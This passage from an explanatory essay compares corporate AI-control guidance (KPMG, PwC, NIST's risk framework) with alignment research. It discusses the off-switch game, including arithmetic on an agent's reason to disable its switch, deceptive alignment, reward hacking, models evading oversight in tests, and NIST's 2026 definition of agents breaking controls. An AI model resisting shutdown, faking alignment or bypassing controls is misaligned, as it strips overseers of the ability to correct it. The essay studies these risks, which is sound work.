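Real officers make mistakes. If the officer performs like the reviewer in the earlier examples, who stops 40% of bad decisions and 3% of good ones, waiting is worth 0.97 × $900 − 0.60 × $500 = $573, which still beats $400. But if the agent is certain that the customer will gain $1,000, acting at once is worth $1,000 and waiting only $970, so the agent has a reason to disable the switch. The same arithmetic made human review harmful for a very accurate loan model, but here the machine can act on it.

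A machine would sometimes be right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and thought it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They proposed making machines suitably uncertain about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines how hard it is to choose the right amount of uncertainty, because a robot with too much will keep asking and be too inefficient to use. These results apply to idealised agents that already aim to benefit the human, and don't explain how to build one.

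Russell developed the idea for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), subtitled "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". He proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. The book came out four months after KPMG's *Controlling AI*. The executives KPMG described had lost control because they couldn't explain a machine's decisions, whereas Russell worried about a machine that nobody could redirect or stop.

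### Learning goals from people

If designers can't write down what they want, they might be able to point to it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A second model learned to predict these choices by giving every clip a total reward R:

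probability of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

This is the same S-shaped formula as in the loan model. If the first clip's predicted reward is higher by 2, the formula gives about an 88% chance that people will choose it. The agent then trains to maximize this predicted reward, while people compare more clips to improve the predictions.

The method worked with human feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of people's time, though nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. Developers later used the same basic method to train chat assistants. In the enterprise literature, a person usually judged a finished model's decisions one by one. In this method, the person's judgments shaped the agent's goal, which gets much more out of each one. But people still have to recognise good behaviour when they see it, which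 is much harder for a long-term investment plan than for a backflip.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warned that an agent could learn the wrong goal even with the right reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training score will be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned to look for red things will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

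"Risks from Learned Optimization" used the term *outer* alignment problem for the gap between what the programmers want and the training objective, and *inner* alignment problem for the gap between the training objective and the goal the trained system actually pursues. It also described "deceptive alignment", in which a system does well in training only because that helps it reach some other goal later.

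In 2019 this was an argument with toy examples, not an experimental finding, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions for such systems to appear were very poorly understood. The argument also applies only to systems that search for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger and colleagues compared other systems to a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without trying to. The loan model doesn't search for ways to reach a goal either, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

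### The same problems under different names

Much of this would have been familiar to a risk manager, once somebody had translated it:

| Enterprise literature | Alignment research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Distributional shift | Alignment researchers also wanted the system to notice that it was out of its depth |
| Resilience, robustness and security | Robustness | The enterprise literature paid more attention to outside attackers and access to the model |
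| A poor target, or a proxy | Misspecified objective, reward hacking | An agent can actively exploit the flaw |
| Harm to customers or other stakeholders | Negative side effects | Alignment researchers looked for a general penalty, companies for a list of people affected |
| Human review of selected cases | Scalable oversight | Companies checked decisions, while alignment researchers also used the checks for training |
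| Monitoring and explainability | Assurance | Very little |

The two literatures overlap most on drift. Sokalski and colleagues asked companies to detect "concept drift", and Amodei and colleagues used the same phrase for one version of the problem they studied. Amodei and colleagues also discussed a technique that would have been useful to a bank.

In the earlier drift example, the share of applicants under 35 rose from 50% to 70%. Suppose the model was wrong about 4% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones in its original tests, or 6% overall. The bank can give each younger test case a weight of 0.70/0.50 = 1.4 and each older one a weight of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The expected error rate for the new mix is 0.5 × 1.4 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.6 × 8% = 5.2%. The bank can make this estimate without waiting two years to see who defaults.

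A lending model trained on past loans assumes that people with the same application default as often as they used to, which a recession would make false. Amodei and colleagues warned that this assumption can't be tested without new outcomes, so a system relying on it can fail without anyone noticing. They therefore also wanted models to detect unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a person. Singapore's data protection commission later gave companies similar advice about reporting confidence levels.

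PwC illustrated robustness with an example that a machine-learning researcher might have chosen, an altered stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a 30 mph speed limit. KPMG's report also raised side effects, quoting Cathy O'Neil, who wanted to be sure that an algorithm had reached its goal "without having overly negative consequences for any particular stakeholder". Amodei and colleagues likewise wrote that their real concern was harm to other people's interests, so a robot that rearranges the furniture is no problem if everybody likes the result.

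The word "proxy" often meant something different in each field. Sokalski and colleagues warned about inputs that act as proxies, such as a postal code that stands in for ethnicity. Alignment researchers were more concerned with proxies for the goal.

### One health algorithm, read twice

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best case for comparing the two fields. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose which patients with complex needs would get extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated high cost as a sign of high need. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

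As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They described the algorithm, which affected millions of people, as typical of the industry.

This was easy to miss because an algorithm can predict every patient's costs exactly and still favor white patients. As a simplified example, suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $1,500 on each condition of a Black patient, and gives extra help to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. A white patient then qualifies with three conditions, while a Black patient needs four.

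A company following the enterprise literature would treat the case as a failure of fairness and validation. It would ask who owned the algorithm, what it was for and which groups it served badly. These are good questions, but some of the standard tests would miss the problem. In the simplified version, comparing predicted with actual costs for each group would find no error. Removing race and postal code from the inputs would still leave the algorithm predicting costs instead of illness. To find the problem, the tester has to compare the scores with how ill people are. A validator might do that if they took seriously the algorithm's stated purpose of finding sick patients.

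An alignment researcher would call this a specification problem. The designers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained the algorithm to find the most expensive ones. Amodei and colleagues had written that a wrong objective can cause harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, and this is almost a textbook example, since a better algorithm would have predicted the wrong thing more accurately. It is also a problem of scalable oversight, because careful medical assessments cost more than billing records. One remedy would be for doctors to assess a sample of patients thoroughly, so that developers could learn which cheap measurements track need.

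The alignment reading also suggests that the problem could get much worse. Economists' version of it is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The health algorithm only predicted spending and couldn't change it. An agent told to reduce spending might do so by making appointments harder to get, and patients would then look healthier in the records.

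The alignment diagnosis seems more precise, because it places the fault in the objective rather than in the inputs or the accuracy. But nothing in the five problems would have prompted anyone to compare Black and white patients. That comparison came from fairness research, and the enterprise literature at least made someone responsible for responding to it.

### What the company guides left out

The guides discussed at length who had the authority to stop a system, but hardly considered whether the system might interfere with being stopped. Burt and colleagues wanted everyone involved to know how to remove a model and what would replace it. That is enough for a loan model, but not for an agent that can change its own permissions or start another copy of itself.

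PwC expected AI to become easier to control, predicting that the next generation would be more "self-aware" and able to find and fix its own mistakes, including unethical decisions. The off-switch game suggests that control could instead become harder, because a more confident system has more reason to override the people correcting it. PwC offered no evidence for its prediction, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had only a mathematical model.

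The guides also had no equivalent of the red-door problem, in which an agent learns the wrong goal but may remain very capable. They told companies to watch for drift, which usually shows up as falling accuracy. A bank might train an agent to settle complaints fairly, using cases in which the quickest settlement was also the fairest, and the agent may learn to settle them quickly instead. When harder complaints arrive, a dashboard of settlement times would look excellent even if the settlements were unfair.

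Finally, the consultants assumed that the reviewer could tell a good answer from a bad one, which was already doubtful for loan decisions. Alignment researchers treated judging answers as an unsolved problem. In 2018 a group at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that a flaw is easier to spot when an opponent points it out. Neither debate nor learning from preferences gave companies a dependable way to supervise a system that understood the work better than they did.

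### Did the consultants cite alignment research?

Two of the best-known consultancy reports, KPMG's *Controlling AI* and PwC's practical guide, cite no alignment papers. In *Controlling AI*, Sokalski and colleagues used seven of the 11 notes for KPMG's own publications, Forrester surveys and the Wall Street Journal, and two for European policy documents. The other two cite research papers, one on LIME and one connecting deep learning with a theory from physics. PwC's guide has three numbered notes, which cite PwC's own economic forecast, ProPublica and Reuters.

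These two reports are weak evidence about the literature as a whole. Both came from large accounting firms in 2019, and the count leaves out McKinsey, Accenture and nearly all of the books. PwC's report has only three notes, so it could easily have left out research that its staff had read. Timing also limited what KPMG could cite, since Hubinger and colleagues published in the same month and Russell's book came later. The firms may also have picked up ideas without citing them, as PwC's "values misalignment" entry suggests. Sokalski and colleagues wrote that "scalable supervision" was relatively easy for simple rule-based algorithms. The same phrase appears in Amodei and colleagues' abstract, though this may well be a coincidence.

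KPMG's 2018 report and the work of Sanders and Wood cited Nick Bostrom for his warnings about superintelligence, not for technical research. KPMG and PwC did not use alignment research in their advice for practitioners, but *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) did. This research paper, which calls itself a practical guide, describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a landmark and works through its five problems.

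### Attempts to connect the two sides

Academics had a similar split. Baum (2016) reported that many AI researchers disliked the attention going to superintelligence. Kate Crawford of Microsoft called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the sides "presentists" and "futurists". The enterprise literature drew its ideas about fairness and accountability from the presentists, so it probably inherited some of their distance from alignment research.

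Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, thought it was a mistake to separate the two. They argued that policies and collaborations on today's problems could affect what happens with much more powerful systems, and that people working on today's problems could learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term. Their short article cites both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a report by AI Now, a research institute that studies AI's present effects on society.

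Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four separate choices:

- whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects or distant ones;
- whether to prefer well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- whether to consider harms of every size or concentrate on extreme ones.

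A loan model is a current system, but if it keeps rejecting applicants from one district for 20 years, the effects on their children's wealth are long-term. The enterprise literature mostly covered current systems, immediate effects and well-understood problems, and it rarely explained that these were choices.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was the most practical link between the two fields. Its 59 authors included ÓhÉigeartaigh, Prunkl, and people from OpenAI, Google, Intel and several universities. They wanted AI developers to make claims that outsiders could check, and gave ten recommendations, including third-party audits, "red team" exercises in which people try to misuse a system, and bounties for finding biases or safety flaws. A bank could offer such a bounty to anyone who finds a group that its loan model treats badly. Other recommendations,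 such as measuring the computing power behind a project, were aimed at AI laboratories.

KPMG and Brundage and colleagues both held up aviation as a model. KPMG's Sokalski and colleagues admired the industry's rules, its internal practices and passengers' trust in it. Brundage and colleagues were more specific about that trust, writing that passengers rely on laws, institutions and technology rather than on an aircraft maker's publicity about safety. Their point is also a fair criticism of a consultancy selling "trust anchors" that only its clients can inspect.

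Criticism also went the other way. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the 2016 categories against real failures. It is a workshop paper, and its newest references date from 2020. Deborah Raji had also helped write the internal audit framework described earlier. One of the paper's cases was a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The system was safely interruptible in the technical sense, because the driver could have overridden it at any time, but he had come to rely on it too much to do so.

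Raji and Dobbe also examined IBM's Watson at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center, which spent $62 million on the system over five years. Privacy laws prevented Watson from learning from patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on evidence from very few patients, Watson didn't adapt. The categories in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describe this fairly well as a poor proxy for expensive human judgment. But Raji and Dobbe argued that alignment researchers focused too much on what the developer controls and too little on engineering mistakes, company culture and the people affected.

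Their argument is persuasive, but they overstated one piece of evidence. They wrote that the NTSB had declared Uber's poor safety culture the official cause of the Tempe crash, when the agency listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors.

### How wide is the divide?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the academic split between safety and ethics by looking at who had written with whom on 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to 90.7%.

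The gap is real, but its size depends on how it is measured. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords and found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used words from both lists, so many people had some interest in both subjects. The study covers academic conferences, mostly held after the main consultancy reports appeared, so it can't show how much consultants knew.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. The 2020 share was only about 35 papers, so a consultant might have missed them. However, the safety category included only work on highly capable systems, and work on the robustness of ordinary models was counted separately.

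Silva and Oduro found that alignment research also had omissions. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Most leading AI developers' frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities also do not list discrimination as a trigger for action, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. A health system that relied only on a framework without this trigger could repeat the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

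*Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Independent audits are an obvious candidate, because one person may want them to catch discrimination and another to catch a deceptive agent, but both can agree that the auditor needs access to the system.

### Was it reasonable to leave alignment out?

A defender of the consultants could point out that most of the models in the enterprise literature only made recommendations to people. Amodei and colleagues, writing as alignment researchers, thought such systems had relatively limited potential to cause harm. They were more worried about machines that act directly on the world, such as those controlling industrial processes.

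Technical alignment research also offered little that a company could have used. In 2019 learning from preferences worked on video games and simulated robots, the off-switch result was a theorem, and Hubinger and colleagues were asking for more research on inner alignment, which a bank could not have turned into a checklist item. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet set foot. That was sensible advice on priorities for a manager with biased training data and no inventory of models.

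But Ng's comparison doesn't justify ignoring misspecified objectives, which were already causing harm. The health algorithm was an ordinary predictive model of the kind the consultants wrote about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was free, readable and deliberately not about superintelligence, and it had been out for three years when KPMG and PwC published their reports. Both reports would have been better with its explanation of why a system can do exactly what its designers asked and still cause harm.

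Warnings about more advanced systems also didn't depend on those systems arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI in the near future. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was near. Company procedures can last a long time, just as the 2011 banking guidance lasted 15 years, so some preparation would have been worthwhile even for a distant risk.

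Sokalski and colleagues wrote that AI was set to "assume greater autonomy and responsibility" and that it was time to build a framework for it. Amodei and colleagues listed greater autonomy among three trends they expected to make accidents more serious. A consulting firm that predicts more autonomous systems and sells a framework for controlling them should tell its clients where the framework stops working.

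On balance, it was reasonable to leave the off-switch problem out of the instructions for a loan model, but it was a mistake to omit the problem of wrong objectives and not to state the limits of the advice. One page would have been enough to tell companies to check that the target measures what they want, and to get different advice before using any system that can affect its own score or supervision.

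### Microsoft's draft code and the insider comparison

By autumn 2026, companies were using agents that could take such actions, and researchers had found that AI models sometimes evade oversight in tests. Ideas from alignment research had begun to appear in Microsoft's own rules. In September the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

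That last requirement addresses Russell's coffee problem by making stopping when asked more important than fetching the coffee. Russell wanted the machine to accept correction because it was unsure what people wanted, whereas Microsoft's draft makes acceptance a rule. A rule is easier to write and test, but a model can follow it in every training exercise and still have learned something slightly different, as in the red-door problem. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there were no results to judge it by.

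In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

Auditors know how to limit the harm an insider can do. A bank doesn't let one employee create a supplier, approve the invoice and send the payment, however honest the employee seems. The same limits on access and separation of duties work on an AI agent even if nobody knows what goal it has learned. This makes the comparison between agents and insiders more useful to a company than most alignment papers of 2016–2020. Auditors' controls can also do a job that alignment researchers had mostly left to others.

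The comparison with an employee is weak in places, because an employee works at human speed, can be in only one place at a time and usually fears losing the job. Two copies of the same model may also share the same fault, so having one approve the other's payments separates duties poorly. A bank can at least test the stop button before relying on it, by having an officer halt an agent halfway through a batch of 200 dummy payments and counting how many still go out.

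## Which of its ideas entered the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards, published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The framework is free, voluntary and meant for any industry, and it covers everything from model inventories to stop buttons. Many of the same topics appear in the consultancies' reports, but the evidence suggests that NIST took most of the ideas from older sources.

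### How NIST made the framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In July 2021 NIST published a request for information, explaining that it wanted to improve how organisations manage AI's risks to individuals, organisations and society (NIST, 2021). A concept paper and three workshops followed. NIST released a first draft in March 2022 and a second that August.

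NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* lists 106 responses to the 2021 request. Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, Booz Allen Hamilton and Deloitte replied, as did Google, IBM and Microsoft. KPMG, PwC and McKinsey, three of the firms that had written most about controlling AI, are not on the list, though they may have taken part later.

Alignment researchers sent comments to NIST. One set came from DeepMind and another from a group of five researchers that included Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four others. In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Englander and Wang (2021) urged NIST to approach the AI safety research community instead of waiting to hear from it.

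### What it asks a company to do

NIST sorted the work into four "functions", which it divided into 19 categories and 72 numbered subcategories. For the loan model, they would work roughly like this:

- **Govern** applies to the whole bank. Its leaders decide who is responsible for AI, how much risk they will accept and which rules every system must follow.
- **Map** is about context. Staff write down what the loan model is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, and then decide whether to go ahead with it at all.
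- **Measure** covers testing, before launch and regularly afterwards. Some of the assessors should be people who did not build the model.
- **Manage** is where the bank acts on the results. It ranks the risks, decides which to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept, and plans for failures.

NIST also listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Validity and reliability, counted as one, are the base for the others, because a secure and well-explained model is useless if its answers are wrong. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST warned that the characteristics can conflict, and that people can measure a trade-off without knowing how to resolve it. The COMPAS dispute is a good example.

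The framework leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the company. A bank could follow every subcategory and still decide, with perfect documentation, to accept a model that wrongly refuses many seasonal workers. NIST also conceded that the framework alone would not give anyone the right incentives. In 2023 it had no evidence that the framework made AI more trustworthy, and it left evaluations of this to "future NIST activities".

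### How to tell influence from resemblance

If a consultancy and NIST both recommend keeping a list of models, NIST may have learned the idea from the consultancy, or both may have learned it from banks. When NIST did borrow an idea, there is often evidence of it. NIST might cite the earlier text, or the people who wrote that text might have helped with NIST's work or sent comments that match a later change. The framework might also share an unusual structure or phrase with the earlier text.

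Without such a trace, a shared source is usually the better explanation for a similarity. The obvious candidates are the banking guidance SR 11-7, NIST's own cybersecurity framework, and the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.

Below, "shown" means NIST cited or reused guidance written for companies, and a shared source doesn't explain the resemblance. "Likely" means a company asked for something specific and the final framework contains it. "Unproven" means a shared source explains the resemblance at least as well as borrowing does.

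### What the consultants asked for

The consultancies did not supply the framework's four functions, Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. They mostly advised NIST to copy its own earlier work. Deloitte (2021) recommended a flexible tool similar to NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. Boston Consulting Group's *Request for Information* (2021) said those two frameworks would be "great models". Much of that short letter was about how responsible AI raises profits. When NIST published the concept paper, which already included the four functions, BSA, a software industry group, was pleased that its structure so closely resembled NIST's earlier work.

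Accenture's *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2021) has the most direct connection to the business books, because Paul Daugherty, co-author of *Human + Machine*, signed the covering letter. It presented Accenture's framework, whose four pillars are "Principles & Governance", "Risk, Policy & Control", "Technology & Enablers" and "Culture & Training". NIST's text covers all four subjects, as almost any management framework would, but NIST did not organise its work around them.

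NIST's request for information had also named most of the trustworthy characteristics before anyone replied. It listed accuracy, explainability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security and reducing harmful bias, and treated accountability, fairness and transparency separately as "principles". Deloitte wanted accountability added to the characteristics, and Accenture found the distinction between characteristics and principles unclear. Accenture's *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2022), a response to the first draft, objected to another distinction, between "technical" and "socio-technical" characteristics, because all of them required human input. In the final version, accountability is a characteristic, there is no separate list of principles, and NIST describes all the characteristics as "socio-technical system attributes". These changes match the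 two firms' requests closely enough that the firms probably influenced them, though others may have made the same points.

Accenture probably also had some influence on how NIST wrote about human performance. Its 2022 letter asked NIST to compare AI with the human process it replaces, which Accenture called the "human-baseline approach". Its example was software that reviews medical claims with 90% accuracy, when the current manual process may be only 75% accurate. The first draft probably didn't make this comparison clearly, since Accenture asked for it, and the final framework includes a short passage headed "Human baseline".

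NIST was rightly more cautious than Accenture. It agreed that companies need a baseline, but pointed out that AI systems carry out different tasks from people and perform tasks differently. In Accenture's example, the software's 1,000 mistakes might mainly affect patients with one rare disease, who would have been better off with the clerks.

The consultants brought the work of some critics of the business literature to NIST's attention. Deloitte complained that organisations lacked the tools to put ethics into practice, and cited Mittelstadt's paper on why principles are not enough.

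### Eight ideas and where they came from

The framework itself cites standards bodies and public institutions but no consultancies or technology companies. The Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, provides better evidence. It suggests actions for each subcategory and lists sources, including dozens in the chapter on *Govern*, the first function. NIST has added a few sources since 2023, so a citation in the Playbook is good evidence that NIST knew a text, but weaker evidence of where an idea began.

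| Idea | Main subcategories | Best explanation | Link to the business literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all AI systems | GOVERN 1.6 | Bank guidance, which NIST cites | Unproven |
| Named responsibility | GOVERN 2.1, 2.3 | Bank guidance, which NIST cites | Unproven |
| A documented risk tolerance | GOVERN 1.3, MAP 1.5 | Bank guidance, plus a request from Accenture | Likely, for MAP 1.5 |
| Human oversight | GOVERN 3.2, MAP 3.5 | Several sources, including Singapore's guidance for companies | Shown, for part of it |
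| Testing before release | MEASURE 2.5, MANAGE 1.1 | Validation in banking and engineering | Unproven |
| Monitoring after release | MEASURE 2.4, MANAGE 4.1 | Bank guidance | Unproven |
| AI from other companies | GOVERN 6.1, 6.2, MANAGE 3.1 | Bank rules on vendors' models and cybersecurity rules on suppliers | Unproven |
| Switching a system off | GOVERN 1.7, MANAGE 2.4 | A 2020 executive order | Unproven |

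NIST and Deloitte both recommended inventories, and both had learned from the same guidance on model risk management. NIST described the inventory as a common element of traditional model risk management and referred readers to the page on inventories in a handbook for bank examiners. Deloitte's 2021 letter, which recommended inventories, said elsewhere that the firm's focus on accountability came from its experience with model risk management, and named SR 11-7.

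Monitoring was also an older idea. Accenture wanted systems that detect drift, and Deloitte wanted continuous monitoring, but bank regulators had already told banks in 2011 to keep checking their models.

Accenture asked NIST to state explicitly, under Govern, that companies must determine, approve and document their risk thresholds. In the final version, NIST instead used MAP 1.5 to tell companies to determine and document their risk tolerances, and left out "approve". The omission matters a little, because without senior approval a data science team may choose whatever threshold is convenient.

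Singapore's framework connects this literature to NIST's guidance on human oversight. In its Playbook, NIST cites a World Economic Forum companion to that framework and suggests asking whether staff have the training to interpret a model's output and detect bias in data. Singapore's data protection commission had given companies nearly the same advice. NIST also cited two of the sceptics, Elish on moral crumple zones and Green on the flaws of oversight policies. In the framework itself, NIST wrote that researchers still needed to study how far people have the power and the incentive to challenge an AI system, and suggested collecting data on how often they overrule it and why.

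MANAGE 2.4 asks for mechanisms, with clear responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. Those three verbs come from an executive order of December 2020, which told federal agencies to maintain such mechanisms for their own AI. Burt and colleagues' advice on withdrawing models may still have influenced NIST.

### The texts NIST did use

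The evidence of influence is strongest for practical documents by engineers and researchers. NIST cited *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, *Datasheets for Datasets* and IBM's similar "FactSheets" of 2019 for its advice on documentation, GOVERN 1.4. The first two had authors at large technology companies, and Accenture also recommended them in its 2022 letter. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to document their models, but the guidance had no standard one- or two-page card with separate results for each group. The citations show that these documents influenced NIST, but the influence was modest because NIST did not make the cards compulsory.

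NIST's Playbook also cites *Responsible Machine Learning*, a short manual by Hall, Gill and Cox. The citation appears beside SR 11-7 under GOVERN 4.1, where NIST recommends "effective challenge" and the three lines of defence. Both ideas are older than the manual, but its first author, Patrick Hall, also co-wrote a March 2022 NIST paper on managing bias in AI that covered them. Another of that paper's six authors, Andrew Burt, had adapted SR 11-7 for machine learning in *Beyond Explainability*. In April 2022, Accenture wrote to NIST asking it to add the paper's advice on governance to the framework.

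The business literature helped bring bank methods to NIST, mainly through a practitioners' manual and two people who knew the banking rules well. There is no similar evidence of influence from the best-known consultancy reports of 2019. KPMG's four trust anchors and PwC's five dimensions overlap with NIST's characteristics, but so does almost every set of AI principles from those years.

### Harm beyond the company

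NIST differed most from the bank template and many consultancy reports in whose losses it counted. It wrote that AI could harm individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. Its request for information had already mentioned individuals and society, so NIST had planned this wider scope before the consultants replied.

NIST also recognised that AI systems can harm people who don't use them. A refused loan applicant, for example, does not use the loan model, and under SR 11-7 the bank could treat that person mainly as a legal risk. Under MEASURE 3.3, companies should give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. Under MANAGE 1.4, they should document the risks that remain for end users and for organisations that acquire the system. MEASURE 2.12 adds the environmental impact of training and running models, which a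 conventional model validator would not have examined.

The framework would also help with the problem of wrong objectives, which the best-known consultancy reports had largely missed. NIST warned that people can game or oversimplify a measurement. In MAP 2.3, it calls for "construct validation", which means checking that a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. A team that did this properly for the health algorithm would have asked whether spending is a fair measure of illness. Construct validation deserved a page of its own, but it is easy to overlook in a list of technical considerations within one of 72 subcategories.

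NIST was firmer than most business authors about stopping AI projects. It wrote that if severe harm is occurring or imminent, or if there are catastrophic risks, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks. The consultancies are unlikely to be the source of this idea. UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) had urged NIST to consider global catastrophes, and the Playbook cites a 2022 paper on catastrophic AI risks. But the framework is voluntary, so the company that wants to launch a system also decides whether its risks are catastrophic.

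### When a system leaves its intended use

NIST wrote a good deal about systems that operate outside their intended use, and usually meant one of two things.

Under the framework's Map function, a company should anticipate uses of an AI system that its developers did not plan. If a bank's marketing department uses its loan model to decide who gets a credit card offer, the model may be scoring people unlike anyone in its training data. NIST wanted systems to limit the harm they do in unexpected settings, and under MEASURE 2.6 a company checks whether a system can fail safely when used beyond the limits of its knowledge. For the loan model, failing safely might mean sending the case to an underwriter instead of returning a confident score.

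When a system stops working as expected, NIST's remedies include monitoring it in real time and being able to shut it down, modify it or have a person intervene. NIST thus treated the power to stop a system as part of safety, and that power is closer to the ordinary meaning of control than signed approvals are. NIST goes further in the Playbook, where it asks whether the person who receives complaints about an AI system has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" it. At many of the companies in the interview studies, that person would not have had this authority.

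NIST, like the consultancies, assumed that a deactivated system would stay off. The risks it listed included side effects that companies cannot predict or detect, and failures of large pre-trained models that are hard to foresee. It did not discuss a system that might work around the restrictions on it. Alignment researchers had commented on the framework, and the text includes their concern about catastrophe but not the possibility that a system might resist being turned off.

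### Generative AI and an unfinished revision

ChatGPT appeared two months before version 1.0 of the framework. In that version, NIST wrote that existing guidance could not deal with the risks of generative AI, and named large language models as a possible subject for a later "profile", which adapts the framework to a particular technology or use. NIST published that profile in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*.

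The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confidently stated falsehoods and help with making weapons. It attaches suggested actions to the existing subcategories, so the structure was flexible enough for a new kind of AI. For example, a bank that uses a language model to draft refusal letters can keep its inventory and named owners, and add a check for invented reasons.

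In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. According to NIST, it must remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 doesn't mention misinformation or climate change by name, although it does cover environmental impact. The order most clearly applies to GOVERN 3, which calls for companies to prioritize diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce. GOVERN 3.2, on who oversees AI systems, is in the same category, so the editors may need to move it.

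More than a year later, NIST's site still lists the revised version as in progress, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after the revision is finished. The order doesn't mention inventories, testing, monitoring or shutdown, so a bank that already has these in place has little reason to wait for the revision. NIST's AI topic page, updated in September 2026, also lists a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

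### When the system breaks the controls

NIST returned to the question of shutdown in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which it wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super Intelligence" is the government's new name for AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though companies that use such agents may also apply it. Like the framework, it is voluntary.

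The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. Examples include making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders and exploiting a weakness that a person left in the system by mistake. An event is a near-miss if no such incident occurred but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

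This is a much narrower meaning of losing control than the one in the consultancy reports of 2019, and in one respect a more alarming one. Four things that might happen to a bank whose agent processes loans show the difference:

| What happens | In the 2019 reports | Under the 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
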